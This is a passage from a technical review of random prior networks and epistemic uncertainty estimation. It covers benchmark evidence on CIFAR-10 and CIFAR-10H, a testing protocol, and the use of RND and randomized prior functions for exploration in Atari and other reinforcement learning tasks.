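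Some recent users accept the criticism and treat the estimate as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which infers the relevance of search results from clicks, acknowledges that its training won't in theory converge to an appropriate distribution. It uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. The settings can vary a lot between datasets. The software library described in *probly* (2026) uses a final penalty of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, so vacuities from the two models are hardly comparable.

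Shen and colleagues propose restoring uncertainty about the weights by training several models on random resamples of the data and distilling their predictions into one network. This loses some of the computational savings that made the approach attractive. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) instead replaces probability with *possibility theory*, which rates each candidate by its most plausible explanation rather than by summing over all of them. The paper still approximates the result with a Dirichlet distribution, and it reports performance that matches or beats similar methods.

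The Dirichlet shape is itself restrictive, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) argues that the predictions of real networks rarely fit it. Suppose the plausible predictions for a photograph all give "fox" a probability of 0.2 but divide the rest differently between "cat" and "dog", which average 0.4 each. The variance for "fox" should be zero, but in a Dirichlet distribution with these means it is always two thirds of the variance for "cat", because a single precision parameter controls the spread of every class.

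## Testing whether the estimates can be trusted

Unlike the Dirichlet methods, random priors come with a proof that their uncertainty estimates are conservative. But no proof can show that the estimates are small enough on familiar photographs to be useful. The main evidence on this comes from the image experiments in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*.

### Four familiar classes and six excluded ones

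Ciosek and colleagues trained every method on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then measured how well its uncertainty separated images of those classes from images of the other six. They repeated the test with SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The other methods were dropout and deep ensembles, with and without *adversarial training*, which also trains each network on images altered slightly to raise its loss. The table gives the AUROC for the six excluded classes.

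| Method | One network or pair | Ten networks or pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random priors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Dropout came last in the one-network comparison, with 0.77. On house numbers, the top two methods switched places, with adversarially trained ensembles scoring 0.99 and random priors 0.97. Oddly, random priors did worse on house numbers than on the excluded classes, which look much more like the training images. House-number images are fairly smooth, so perhaps a random network's outputs vary less across them and the predictor makes smaller errors.

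The lead of random priors over ensembles depends on which kind of ensemble is used. Adversarial training raised a single network's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.96, which is more than adding nine plain networks did. Taking standard errors into account, Ciosek and colleagues describe random priors as slightly better than adversarially trained ensembles with one network and about the same with ten. The choice of test images probably contributes little to these errors. With 4,000 familiar and 6,000 unfamiliar images, the standard error from that choice would be only about 0.002 for an AUROC of 0.96. Retraining from new random weights could easily change the score by more.

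The score of 0.82 in the one-network column must come from the network's class probabilities, because a single network has no other members to compare its predictions with. The column therefore isn't really a comparison with ensembles. An ensemble of two would be a fairer match, because random priors also require training two networks, the classifier and the predictor.

The perfect score is also surprising. It means practically every excluded image had a higher copying error than practically every familiar one, even though the predictor is trained without class labels and photographs of different animals share colours, shapes and backgrounds. A replication should first rule out memorisation. Predictors usually copy the prior better on their training images than on new images of the same classes, so using training images as the familiar set would inflate the AUROC. Reporting the error separately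 for training images, new images of the four classes and excluded images would show whether memorisation explains the score.

### Predictors that had not finished learning

The predictors' copying error on the training set was 0.57. The posterior variance at a noise-free training input is zero, so all of this error comes from imperfect fitting. The lower bound in Proposition 1 still holds for these predictors, but the convergence result in Proposition 2 doesn't apply, because it assumes the training error vanishes.

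The fitting error varies between inputs, so subtracting 0.57 everywhere, as if it were noise, would be unsafe. Suppose the posterior variance at some input is 0.36 and imperfect fitting adds 0.44, for an expected error of 0.80. Subtracting 0.57 would leave an estimate of 0.23, which is below the posterior variance and therefore no longer conservative.

To see how random priors perform when the predictors do converge, Ciosek and colleagues kept the same network but cut the training set to 75 images. The training error then fell almost to zero, and random priors clearly beat the other methods. But the smaller training set also put the other methods at a disadvantage. A classifier can hardly learn four classes from about 19 images each, and an ensemble's uncertainty depends on what its classifiers have learned, while random priors don't need to learn the classes. A cleaner test would keep the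 full training set and either enlarge the predictors or train them for longer.

Another ablation varied the scale of the prior's random weights. The AUROC was fairly stable when the scale changed within about one order of magnitude. This is reassuring for detecting unfamiliar images, but it does little to show whether the size of the estimate is right, because the size changes with the scale even if the ranking doesn't.

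### An unusual test of calibration

The 2020 paper also reports a test of calibration. Ciosek and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy on all images whose uncertainty was below a threshold and checked whether accuracy rose as the threshold fell. This is closer to *selective prediction*, in which a model declines to answer when its uncertainty is high, than to the usual test of calibration, which compares stated confidence with how often the classifier is right. The usual test would require converting the copying error into a probability first.

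The test set contained all ten classes, but the classifier could predict only four of them, so it was certain to be wrong on 60% of the images. A method could therefore do well just by detecting the excluded classes. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of the images from the four familiar classes, and the uncertainty estimate ranks every familiar image as less uncertain than every excluded one but orders the familiar images at random. Accuracy is then 90% on both the least uncertain 10% of images and the least uncertain 40%, and falls to 36% on the full set. The curve looks good even though the estimate contains no information about which familiar images the classifier gets wrong.

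Random priors don't classify images. Their class predictions came from an adversarially trained ensemble, so the height of their curve partly depends on that ensemble's accuracy. Using the same predictions for every method would have isolated the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

The abstract of the 2020 paper claims that random priors "outperform deep ensembles in practice". The paper's conclusion, which fits the results better, says that they perform "similarly" in a typical setting, and better when the predictors reach almost zero training error. The AUROC and the accuracy curve depend only on how the estimates rank the images, so neither tests whether the estimates are conservative.

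### Newer tests of the copying error

Zanger and colleagues test the size of the estimate in a small experiment that compares RND errors with ensemble variances. In their narrower networks, the two quantities were less closely correlated and differed in scale. Even at infinite width, they would typically differ by about 9%, because each estimate has a relative error of about 6%.

However, the reference values came from other trained networks. At ordinary widths, an ensemble and an RND pair could agree while both differ from the exact GP posterior. Comparing both methods with the exact posterior would have been more informative, and with only ten training points it would have been easy to compute. The test points also came from the same distribution as the training points, so the experiment didn't include inputs from outside that distribution.

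*Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tracked the highest RND uncertainty over an agent's first 1,000 episodes. This uncertainty fell sharply in the first few episodes and then settled near zero. This is expected if the agent keeps returning to familiar states, but it would also happen if the predictor copied the prior everywhere.

These tests show that the copying error behaves roughly as the theory predicts on small problems. Neither test repeats the CIFAR-10 comparison, so the evidence for the strongest claims about images still comes from the original experiments.

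### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as predicting errors

An uncertainty estimate can also be judged by how well it identifies avoidable error. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) calls this error *regret*, the difference between a model's expected loss and the loss of the best possible predictor. For a Bayesian model with squared loss, the posterior variance equals the expected regret under the model's posterior.

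Suppose 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog, while a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. Its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The best possible prediction, 0.6, has an expected error of 0.24, so the regret is 0.09. If everyone calls another image a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, the regret is the same, but the total error is only 0.09.

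Computing regret requires knowing how people's answers are distributed, so a dataset with one label per image isn't enough. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also used eight image collections from the DCIC suite, of subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, a set of faces with several guesses of each person's age. They ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified regret, then compared this ranking with those from other common tests. The table gives the rank correlations.

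| Ranking compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, with another random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| OOD detection, near / far | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, how well a method detects unfamiliar images barely predicts how well it identifies avoidable error. The regret ranking is stable, as the high correlation between seeds shows. However, the result depends on the loss. The CIFAR-10H figures in the table use the logarithmic loss, while under squared error or classification error the correlation with OOD detection ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. With only fourteen methods, unrelated rankings typically have correlations of up to about 0.28 in either direction by chance, so the exact values are only rough.

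The disagreement has a theoretical explanation. The best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the input's probability density under the unfamiliar source divided by its density under the familiar one. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels or on how well the model predicts them. A model trained on enough examples of straight lines may predict correctly far outside its training range. A correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty would then be low there, and would get a poor AUROC for not flagging those inputs as unfamiliar.

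Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the opposite failure with a one-dimensional problem in which the true function oscillates rapidly in one region, training data are scarce in another, and labels are noisy in a third. The ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs selects the region with little data, while the ideal regret score selects places where the prediction is wrong. A random prior's copying error does not depend on the labels. It would therefore probably be high where data are scarce and low where the true function oscillates rapidly, if the prior is smooth and the training points are dense enough for the predictor to copy it.

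None of the methods named in the main text of the study uses a copying error, so this is a prediction about random priors rather than a result. The measured regret also includes error from an unsuitable architecture or incomplete training, which a posterior variance isn't meant to cover. Still, the study makes the near-perfect AUROC in the 2020 paper weaker evidence that the estimates measure epistemic uncertainty.

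Selective prediction agreed with regret much better, partly because of the datasets. When most errors are avoidable, ranking images by total error gives nearly the same order as ranking them by regret. On Treeversity#6, one of the tree collections, networks trained on the full distribution of human labels had mostly unavoidable errors left. For these networks, the correlation between ranking methods by selective prediction and ranking them by regret dropped to 0.25.

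### Joint predictions with and without prior functions

All the tests so far evaluate predictions for one input at a time. The Neural Testbed, an open-source benchmark, instead scores joint predictions on synthetic classification problems whose labels come from randomly generated neural networks. Osband and colleagues used it to compare the epinet with a plain network, dropout, ensembles with and without prior functions, and several approximate Bayesian methods.

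After tuning, all the methods had similar marginal losses and differed only in joint loss. The epinet did much better than a plain ensemble of 100 networks, although the whole model was less than twice the size of one ensemble member. Adding prior functions improved the ensemble and was necessary for good results when training data were scarce. This fits the earlier example in which ensemble members agreed without evidence because all the labels were zero. The epinet still gave a better trade-off between joint loss and computation than the ensemble with prior functions.

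The benchmark suits random priors unusually well because random networks generate its labels, so a random network is close to the correct prior. There is no guarantee of this on real tasks, and tests by Wang-Henderson and colleagues show how much the choice of prior can matter. They drew functions from a GP, distorted them so that their values were skewed and bounded, and included an exact GP as a baseline. The usual epinet prior gave poor joint predictions. Passing the inputs through random cosine waves first made the prior less linear and improved the joint predictions, even without pretraining.

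On ImageNet, adding an epinet to a ResNet hardly changed the ResNet's accuracy or marginal loss, and the epinet's joint predictions beat those of an ensemble of 100 networks. The epinet also had a lower joint loss than four other uncertainty methods, each tuned to minimize joint loss without worsening its marginal loss. Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar. However, the ImageNet ensembles had no prior functions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the epinet's design and how much from having a prior.

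How a test selects its inputs also matters. Ten random photographs are usually mostly unrelated, so multiplying ten marginal predictions works almost as well as a proper joint prediction. Osband and colleagues therefore use *dyadic sampling*, which draws two inputs and repeats them to fill the set. Errors at repeated inputs are strongly related, so a model that ignores this gets a much higher loss.

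Repeating images creates a new problem if each has only one recorded label. Suppose people are evenly split on whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck, but the dataset records only "rabbit". Repeating the drawing with that label gives a much higher loss to a model that correctly assigns each answer a probability of 50% than to one that wrongly assigns nearly all the probability to "rabbit". Using images with several human labels, such as those in CIFAR-10H, would avoid rewarding this mistake.

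### A test protocol

A sensible first test uses a problem whose answer is known. One can choose a few dozen training inputs, compute the posterior variance from the GP formula with the random network's kernel, and train predictor-prior pairs on the same inputs. If the kernel has no convenient formula, the covariance of the outputs of several thousand random networks approximates it well. The guarantee concerns an average over priors, so the posterior variance should be compared with the average error of many pairs. With 20 pairs of 512 outputs each, the average has a relative standard error of about 1.4%. If the posterior variance is 0.36, an average below about 0.35 suggests a mistake, such as using the same random seed for the predictor and the prior.

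This check should also report how far the estimate exceeds the posterior variance, because an estimate that is much too large, such as 1,000, would still pass. The check can reveal programming errors and networks too narrow for the theory to apply. However, the tester chose a problem for which the kernel is correct, so the check can't show whether the kernel suits the real task.

Interval coverage tests the uncertainty estimates against real labels. For each held-out example, the tester adds the noise variance to the epistemic variance and takes the prediction plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. If the errors are roughly normal and the variances are right, about 90 of 100 such intervals contain the label. The standard deviation of that count is only 3, so a count of 78 or 97 is unlikely to be due to chance. A count of 78 means that the intervals are overconfident and, for normal errors,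 suggests that the estimated total variance is about 56% of what it should be. A count of 97 means that the intervals are conservative and suggests that the variance is about 1.7 times what it should be.

Coverage can be good even when the epistemic estimate is bad, if most of the uncertainty is noise. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the correct epistemic variance is 0.04. Replacing the epistemic variance with zero lowers the coverage only from 90% to 89.3%, a difference that would take thousands of test examples to detect. Coverage is also an average, so the tester should compute it separately for inputs with low and high estimated uncertainty. Estimates from random priors aren't in the units of the labels, so the tester should first rescale them, using different examples from the ones used for testing.

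Both *near* and *far* unfamiliar sets are useful for testing OOD detection. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near because it also contains small photographs of objects, while house numbers or noise are far. Paplhám and colleagues found that methods ranked similarly on the two kinds of test on CIFAR-10H, with a correlation of 0.92. Both tests are still useful, because a method can rank well on both and yet miss most of the near images. The order of random priors and adversarially trained ensembles also reversed between the excluded classes and the house numbers.

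In a test of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the familiar images must be new to every network, and the unfamiliar sets must not be used to choose the prior's scale. Even then, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs but also flags 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. The tester should therefore report the false-alarm rate at the threshold the application would use. OOD detection also doesn't measure whether the uncertainty estimates are the right size, and it gives little evidence of where the predictions are wrong.

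Joint log-loss is a useful additional test when a decision involves several inputs at once, though it can't be used on standard predictor-prior pairs. The score depends on the number of sampled functions. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and an ensemble of ten confident members covers at most ten of them, so its joint loss may be very high even if its variance at each input is about right. The theorem that connects joint loss with good decisions requires a sufficiently small loss, so if two models are both far from optimal, the one with the lower loss may not make the better decisions.

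The last test measures how well the estimate guides decisions. If it will be used to choose molecules for the laboratory, the test should count the rounds needed to find a good one, over many random seeds, and compare the result with random and greedy choices. Wang-Henderson and colleagues used 20 seeds in their search for cancer drugs. They also found that the number of sampled functions needed to judge a batch reliably grows with the square of the batch size, which suggests hundreds for a batch of 25. In a second search, through the library of the drug company Terray Therapeutics, the pretrained epinet needed up to ten times fewer rounds. Those data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

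If a model may decline to answer, the best rule for rejecting inputs depends on which losses the user wants to limit. Paplhám and colleagues prove that, when the user limits both the average error and the average regret, the best rule rejects inputs with a high weighted sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, where the epistemic part gets at least as much weight as the aleatoric part. Suppose one image has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.24 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.01, while another has 0.05 and 0.15. A rule with equal weights rejects the first image before the second, but a rule that uses only epistemic uncertainty rejects the second image first. Random priors estimate only epistemic uncertainty, so a user who cares about total error needs a separate estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

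An uncertainty estimate that works well for one decision may not work well for another. Paplhám and colleagues tried using the true regret, which no real method could know, to choose images for labelling. On the DCIC collections, this did no better than random choice and often did worse. Simple scores, such as the entropy of the network's prediction, generally worked better. Labelling an image with a large avoidable error can still do almost nothing to improve the network's predictions on other images.

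Success in a decision task also doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimate is good, because a more accurate predictor can improve decisions too. Random priors make the two effects easy to separate because they leave the predictions unchanged. The tester can keep the same prediction network, change only the uncertainty estimate, and see whether the decisions improve.

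## Using the estimates to explore in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, so its uncertainty estimates affect what it learns next. If it underestimates its uncertainty about a promising corridor, it may never enter the corridor and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Agents can use epistemic uncertainty to explore in two main ways. The agent can receive a bonus for reaching states where the uncertainty is high, or it can draw one plausible value function at random and act for a whole *episode* (one attempt at the task, such as a single game) as if that function were correct.

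### Paying the agent for copying error

The bonus approach changes only the reward. In RND, the agent receives the task reward plus the predictor's squared error on the state it just reached. The predictor keeps training on the states the agent visits, so the agent gets a large bonus the first time it enters a room and a smaller one each time it returns. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from the combined reward. Burda and colleagues used *PPO*, a standard algorithm that adjusts the agent's action probabilities in small steps.

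Older methods rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next observation. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television that shows random static, because it can never learn to predict the next frame. RND's predictor isn't trained to forecast random events.

The RND agent divides each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its total discounted bonus, because the raw copying error differs between games and falls during training. Doubling every raw bonus would leave the normalized bonuses unchanged, so the factor of two between the RND error and an ensemble's variance doesn't matter here. Most of the conservatism guarantee doesn't matter here either, because it concerns the absolute size of the estimate.

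Second, the agent estimates the future task reward and the future bonus separately and adds the two values, so it can discount them at different rates. The task reward keeps 99.9% of its value per step of delay and the bonus keeps 99%. After 300 steps, a task reward keeps 74% of its value and a bonus only 5%.

Third, the value of future bonuses carries over from one episode to the next. Suppose an agent in a safe place expects future bonuses worth 10. A risky jump has a 20% chance of reaching a secret room, which would raise the total to 25, and an 80% chance of ending the game. If bonuses stop counting when the game ends, the jump is worth 0.2 × 25 = 5, and the agent stays where it is. If the agent can expect bonuses worth 8 after restarting, the jump is worth 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 11.4, and the agent takes it. The task reward still stops counting at the end of each game, because otherwise the agent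 could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever.

### Scores on hard Atari games

The usual test of exploration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game whose first level has 24 rooms full of keys, locked doors and deadly obstacles. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Burda and colleagues trained agents on it and five other hard games for about two billion frames each. The table gives the average final scores.

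| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Bonus for failing to predict the next frame | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. In the best run on Montezuma's Revenge, which was longer than those in the table, the agent visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and scored 17,500.

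The agent in the third column differs from RND only in that its predictor has to predict random features of the next frame. In Montezuma's Revenge, it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to repeat the previous action 25% of the time, so an agent close to the boundary between the rooms can't tell which one it will be in next. Its prediction error there never goes away, as with the static on the television.

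Burda and colleagues also ran the agent with no task reward. It still found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. The bonus alone produces a lot of exploration, but the high scores also depend on other parts of the agent's design. A longer horizon for the task reward greatly improved the score. Carrying the bonus across episodes helped the agent find more rooms, but the average score stayed about the same. Estimating the values of the two rewards separately did not help by itself, and was useful only because it allows the rewards to follow different rules.

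The agent rarely solved the level's hardest puzzle, which is to save two keys for the two doors in front of the last room. There are four keys for six doors, and each key works once. The agent therefore has to leave two easy doors closed, even though opening them gives an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys comes much later and is too small to compensate, so the agent saved them only by accident. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that coordinate decisions over a long time.

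### The same bonuses on a common agent

A complete agent's score doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2019) tested several bonuses separately on the same agent, Rainbow, which learns the values of actions and combines several earlier improvements. They trained every version for 200 million frames, with five random seeds.

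The oldest bonus in the comparison uses *pseudo-counts*. An agent in a small maze can count its visits to each state and receive a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. In a video game almost every frame is new, so the agent has to estimate the count. A model assigns each frame a probability, and the pseudo-count depends on how much that probability rises when the model is trained on the frame once more. If it rises by 1%, the pseudo-count is 100 and the bonus is 0.1. The probability of a frame unlike any earlier one rises by far more, so its pseudo-count is close to zero.

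On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts matched the newer bonuses, including RND, and reached about 5,000 points. The other methods consistently reached 2,500 and often scored higher. Only *ε-greedy* exploration, which takes a random action with a small probability ε, clearly failed. But on most of the other hard games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on Gravitar they did clearly worse. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that much of the earlier progress on these games came from better learning algorithms.

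They also tested games in which exploration is easy. Pseudo-counts did worse than the alternatives on all but one of these games, while RND only matched ε-greedy. All the bonuses had been tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, which may have made them too strong for games where the ordinary reward is enough to guide the agent.

This isn't a fair test of the full RND agent, because it used the copying error alone, without the separate values or the bonus that carries across episodes, and a tenth as many frames. Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques are missing, but point out that the techniques might help the other bonuses too. The comparison is good evidence that copying error is not a much better novelty signal than a pseudo-count on these games, and that the score of 8,152 depends heavily on the rest of the agent and the length of training.

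### Equal visits, unequal bonuses

Bonuses based on counts have the advantage of being equal for any two states with the same number of visits, which RND doesn't guarantee. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, took 100 states from an agent's stored experience and tracked the RND bonus at five of them. The bonuses differed considerably after equal numbers of visits.

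According to the theory of random priors, the posterior variance at a state is zero after a single visit if there is no noise. If the RND bonus declines gradually over many visits, it does so because gradient descent needs many steps to fit the target, and it fits some targets faster than others. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel games from 32 to 128, they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience so that the bonus wouldn't fade before the agent had learned to use it.

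*Random distribution distillation* (RDD) adds noise to the target. On each visit to a state $s$, the predictor trains on a fresh random value with mean $\mu(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where the mean comes from a fixed random network. If the predictor fits each state separately and perfectly, it outputs the average of the $n$ values it has seen there, and

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h_n(s) - \mu(s))^2\bigr] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} .$$

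The bonus is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the mean, averaged over many outputs. With $\sigma = 1$, it is about 0.25 after four visits and 0.01 after a hundred. Ciosek and colleagues recommended noisy targets for a different reason, to represent label noise, but the result is nearly the same. For a Gaussian process with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1, the posterior variance after $n$ visits to one state is $1/(n+1)$, or 0.2 after four. When states are unrelated, the posterior variance is therefore roughly the reciprocal of the visit count.

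The analysis treats states as independent, which Fang and colleagues list as a limitation because a network gives similar outputs for similar states. They also bound the bonus of an imperfect predictor by $\sigma^2/n$ plus the average squared distance between that predictor and the ideal one. The derivation applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, but this generally requires multiplying the sum of the squared distances by two. For example, if the ideal predictor is 1 above the mean and the actual predictor is 1 above the ideal one, the actual predictor's squared distance from the mean is 4, but the sum of the two smaller squared distances is 2.

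In the RDD paper's experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, RDD scored 8,239 and RND scored 5,494. But RDD's score is hardly better than the 8,152 that the original RND paper reported for RND, and PPO without a bonus scored 0, compared with 2,497 in the RND paper. The baselines may therefore have been weak or had less training. The results also list a standard error of exactly zero on this game for every method except RDD, which is hard to reconcile with five independent training runs. On Gravitar, a related method that averages several random targets did better than RDD. Tying the bonus to the number of visits is a sound idea, but the evidence that it improves scores needs independent replication.

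### Acting on one plausible value function

The second way to explore is *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the agent's beliefs. To do this, the agent can draw one value function from its posterior and take the action with the highest value under that function. Suppose action A is known to be worth 1.0, while the belief about action B is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. A random draw for B exceeds 1.0 about 16% of the time, so the agent tries B that often. If experience reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and the mean stays at 0.5, the agent almost never tries B. This method needs no exploration bonus, and the agent stops exploring B once B has no realistic chance of being better.

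The draw has to reflect only epistemic uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the agent already knows each action's reward distribution. One action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another always gives slightly less than 1, say 0.9. An agent that learns the whole distribution of rewards might mistakenly sample from it instead of from its beliefs about the average reward. It would then draw a 1 for the first action half the time and choose that action, losing 0.4 on average each time. Its average loss would stay at 0.2 per round because it has nothing left to learn.

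Dropout fails in a similar way because the spread of its predictions doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues prove that when two actions have slightly different chances of a reward, the rate at which an agent that samples by dropout chooses the worse action never falls to zero.

In tasks with many steps, the agent keeps the same value function for the whole episode. If it drew a new one at each step, it might set off towards an unexplored room because one function gave that room a high value, then turn back because the next function did not. Keeping one function lets the agent follow a plan long enough to test it. Osband and colleagues call this *deep exploration*.

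### How one-step targets lose uncertainty

An agent rarely learns values from complete episodes. It usually trains on single steps, using its own estimate of what comes next. If action $a$ in state $s$ gave a reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the training target for its value $Q(s,a)$ is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The target is itself uncertain whenever the value of $s'$ is, and this uncertainty ought to pass back to $s$. Lemma 2 in the 2018 paper shows that a common way of training loses it entirely.

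Suppose the belief about the target is a random variable $Y$ with mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$. The method represents the value to be learned by another random variable $X$, with mean $\mu_X$ and variance $\sigma_X^2$, and minimises the average squared difference between independent draws of the two. That average is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X - Y)^2\bigr] = (\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 .$$

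Training can't change $\sigma_Y^2$, and the other two terms are smallest when $\mu_X = \mu_Y$ and $\sigma_X^2 = 0$, so training gives $X$ the right mean but no variance.

For example, suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 without a reward, and the value of state 2 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without discounting, the two states must have equal values, so the standard deviation at state 1 should also be 1, but training sets it to zero. An agent in state 1 choosing between moving to state 2 and a safe alternative then has no reason to investigate, even though the uncertainty is one step away. This happens even if the uncertainty estimate for state 2 is exactly right, so better uncertainty estimates for single inputs wouldn't help.

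The lemma applies to the squared loss with independent draws. Osband and colleagues admit that it may show little more than that this loss is the wrong choice, but note that most methods of this type used it. A loss that compares whole distributions might preserve the variance, but they leave that to later work.

An ensemble can preserve the uncertainty by training each member on its own value estimates. Suppose three members give state 2 the values −1, 1 and 3. If each member trains on its own value for state 2, their values for state 1 also become −1, 1 and 3. If they all train on the average, they all give state 1 a value of 1, and the disagreement is lost. *Bootstrapped DQN with priors* uses the first method, with an ensemble of value networks $Q_k$ that each have their own randomized prior function. Member $k$ uses $Q_k$ on both sides of the training equation, and each step of experience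 has a 50% chance of entering its training data. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one member at random and takes the actions that member values most highly until the episode ends.

The prior functions give the agent a reason to explore even if it has never received a reward. Suppose each of 20 members has a 20% chance that its prior gives an unvisited state a high enough value for the agent to go there. The chance that at least one prior does this is about 99%, and the agent selects that member once every 20 episodes on average. The prior doesn't have to describe a good strategy, because if the agent finds nothing, training corrects that member's value for the state, and the agent tries another unvisited state when it next follows that member.

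### A chain, a pole and a return to Montezuma

Osband and colleagues tested the method on a task where shallow exploration fails. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move to the right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and only an agent that moves right every time reaches the reward of 1, for a total of 0.99. Every other strategy earns zero or less. The agent has two actions, and which one moves it right varies at random from cell to cell, so it can't succeed by always choosing the same one.

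Random actions find the reward about once in $2^N$ episodes, which is roughly a million for $N = 20$ and $10^{18}$ for $N = 60$. The experiments covered grid sizes $N$ from 5 to 60, with 20 ensemble members, five seeds and up to 500,000 episodes. One version of the ensemble had no prior, another had a penalty for moving away from the random initial weights, and a third had added prior functions. All three did much better than ε-greedy, but only the version with prior functions worked on the large grids. The number of episodes it needed to learn grew roughly with the cube of $N$, so doubling $N$ took about eight times as many.

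The criterion for success was lenient. A task counted as learned when the average loss per episode, compared with the best strategy, fell below 0.9. An agent that always gives up loses 0.99 per episode, so an agent can meet the criterion by following the best strategy in about one episode in eleven. An agent that explored at random would still fall far short of that on a large grid.

Osband and colleagues also tested a bonus based on the exact number of visits to each state. This bonus did much worse than the prior functions at every scale tested. They suggest that adding up such bonuses over many steps overstates the total uncertainty. If 100 steps each contribute an independent uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of only 1, because independent errors partly cancel. Adding up the 100 bonuses gives 10. A sampled value function samples all these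 errors jointly, so its spread is closer to the correct 1.

In the second experiment, the agent pushed a cart to swing a hanging pole upright. Each push carried a penalty of 0.1, and the agent earned a reward only when the pole was upright, nearly still and near the centre. Only the ensemble with prior functions ever achieved a positive reward, although the alternatives included D4PG, then a leading algorithm for this kind of control. The scale of the prior mattered here too, as the agent soon learned to stay still with small priors and took longer to unlearn large ones.

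On Montezuma's Revenge, adding prior functions clearly changed the agent's behaviour and improved its scores. However, these results come from only three seeds, and the ensemble members shared most of their network to save computation. Burda and colleagues list this agent among several that performed about as well as the earlier pseudo-count agent, whose best score was 6,600, but did not surpass it.

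The method has theoretical support only in simple cases. For tasks with a small table of states, linear value functions and Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues cite a proof that the total expected loss grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step approaches zero. They describe this as a sanity check rather than a guarantee for deep networks.

### Why learned value functions remain brittle

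Eight years later, these methods still worked on some tasks and failed on others. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) traces this inconsistency to three faults and proposes a remedy for each in an algorithm called DEVOTE.

The first fault is in the prior. Small random ReLU networks are often nearly linear over the range of the data, so fitting them at a few clusters of points also determines their values in between. The estimated uncertainty then collapses in the gaps. DEVOTE uses random functions with a chosen kernel instead:

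$$g(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i) .$$

The phases $b_i$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, and the frequencies $\omega_i$ are normal with standard deviation $1/\ell$. For large $m$, the resulting function is close to a draw from a GP whose correlation between two inputs at distance $r$ is $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$. The *length scale* $\ell$ therefore directly specifies how far away an observation should reduce uncertainty. At a distance of 3, the correlation is 0.01 with $\ell = 1$ and 0.92 with $\ell = 7.5$.

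The second fault appears when a prior function enters the one-step target. With $Q = f + g$, the trainable part $f$ effectively learns from the reward

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma g(s', a') - g(s, a) .$$

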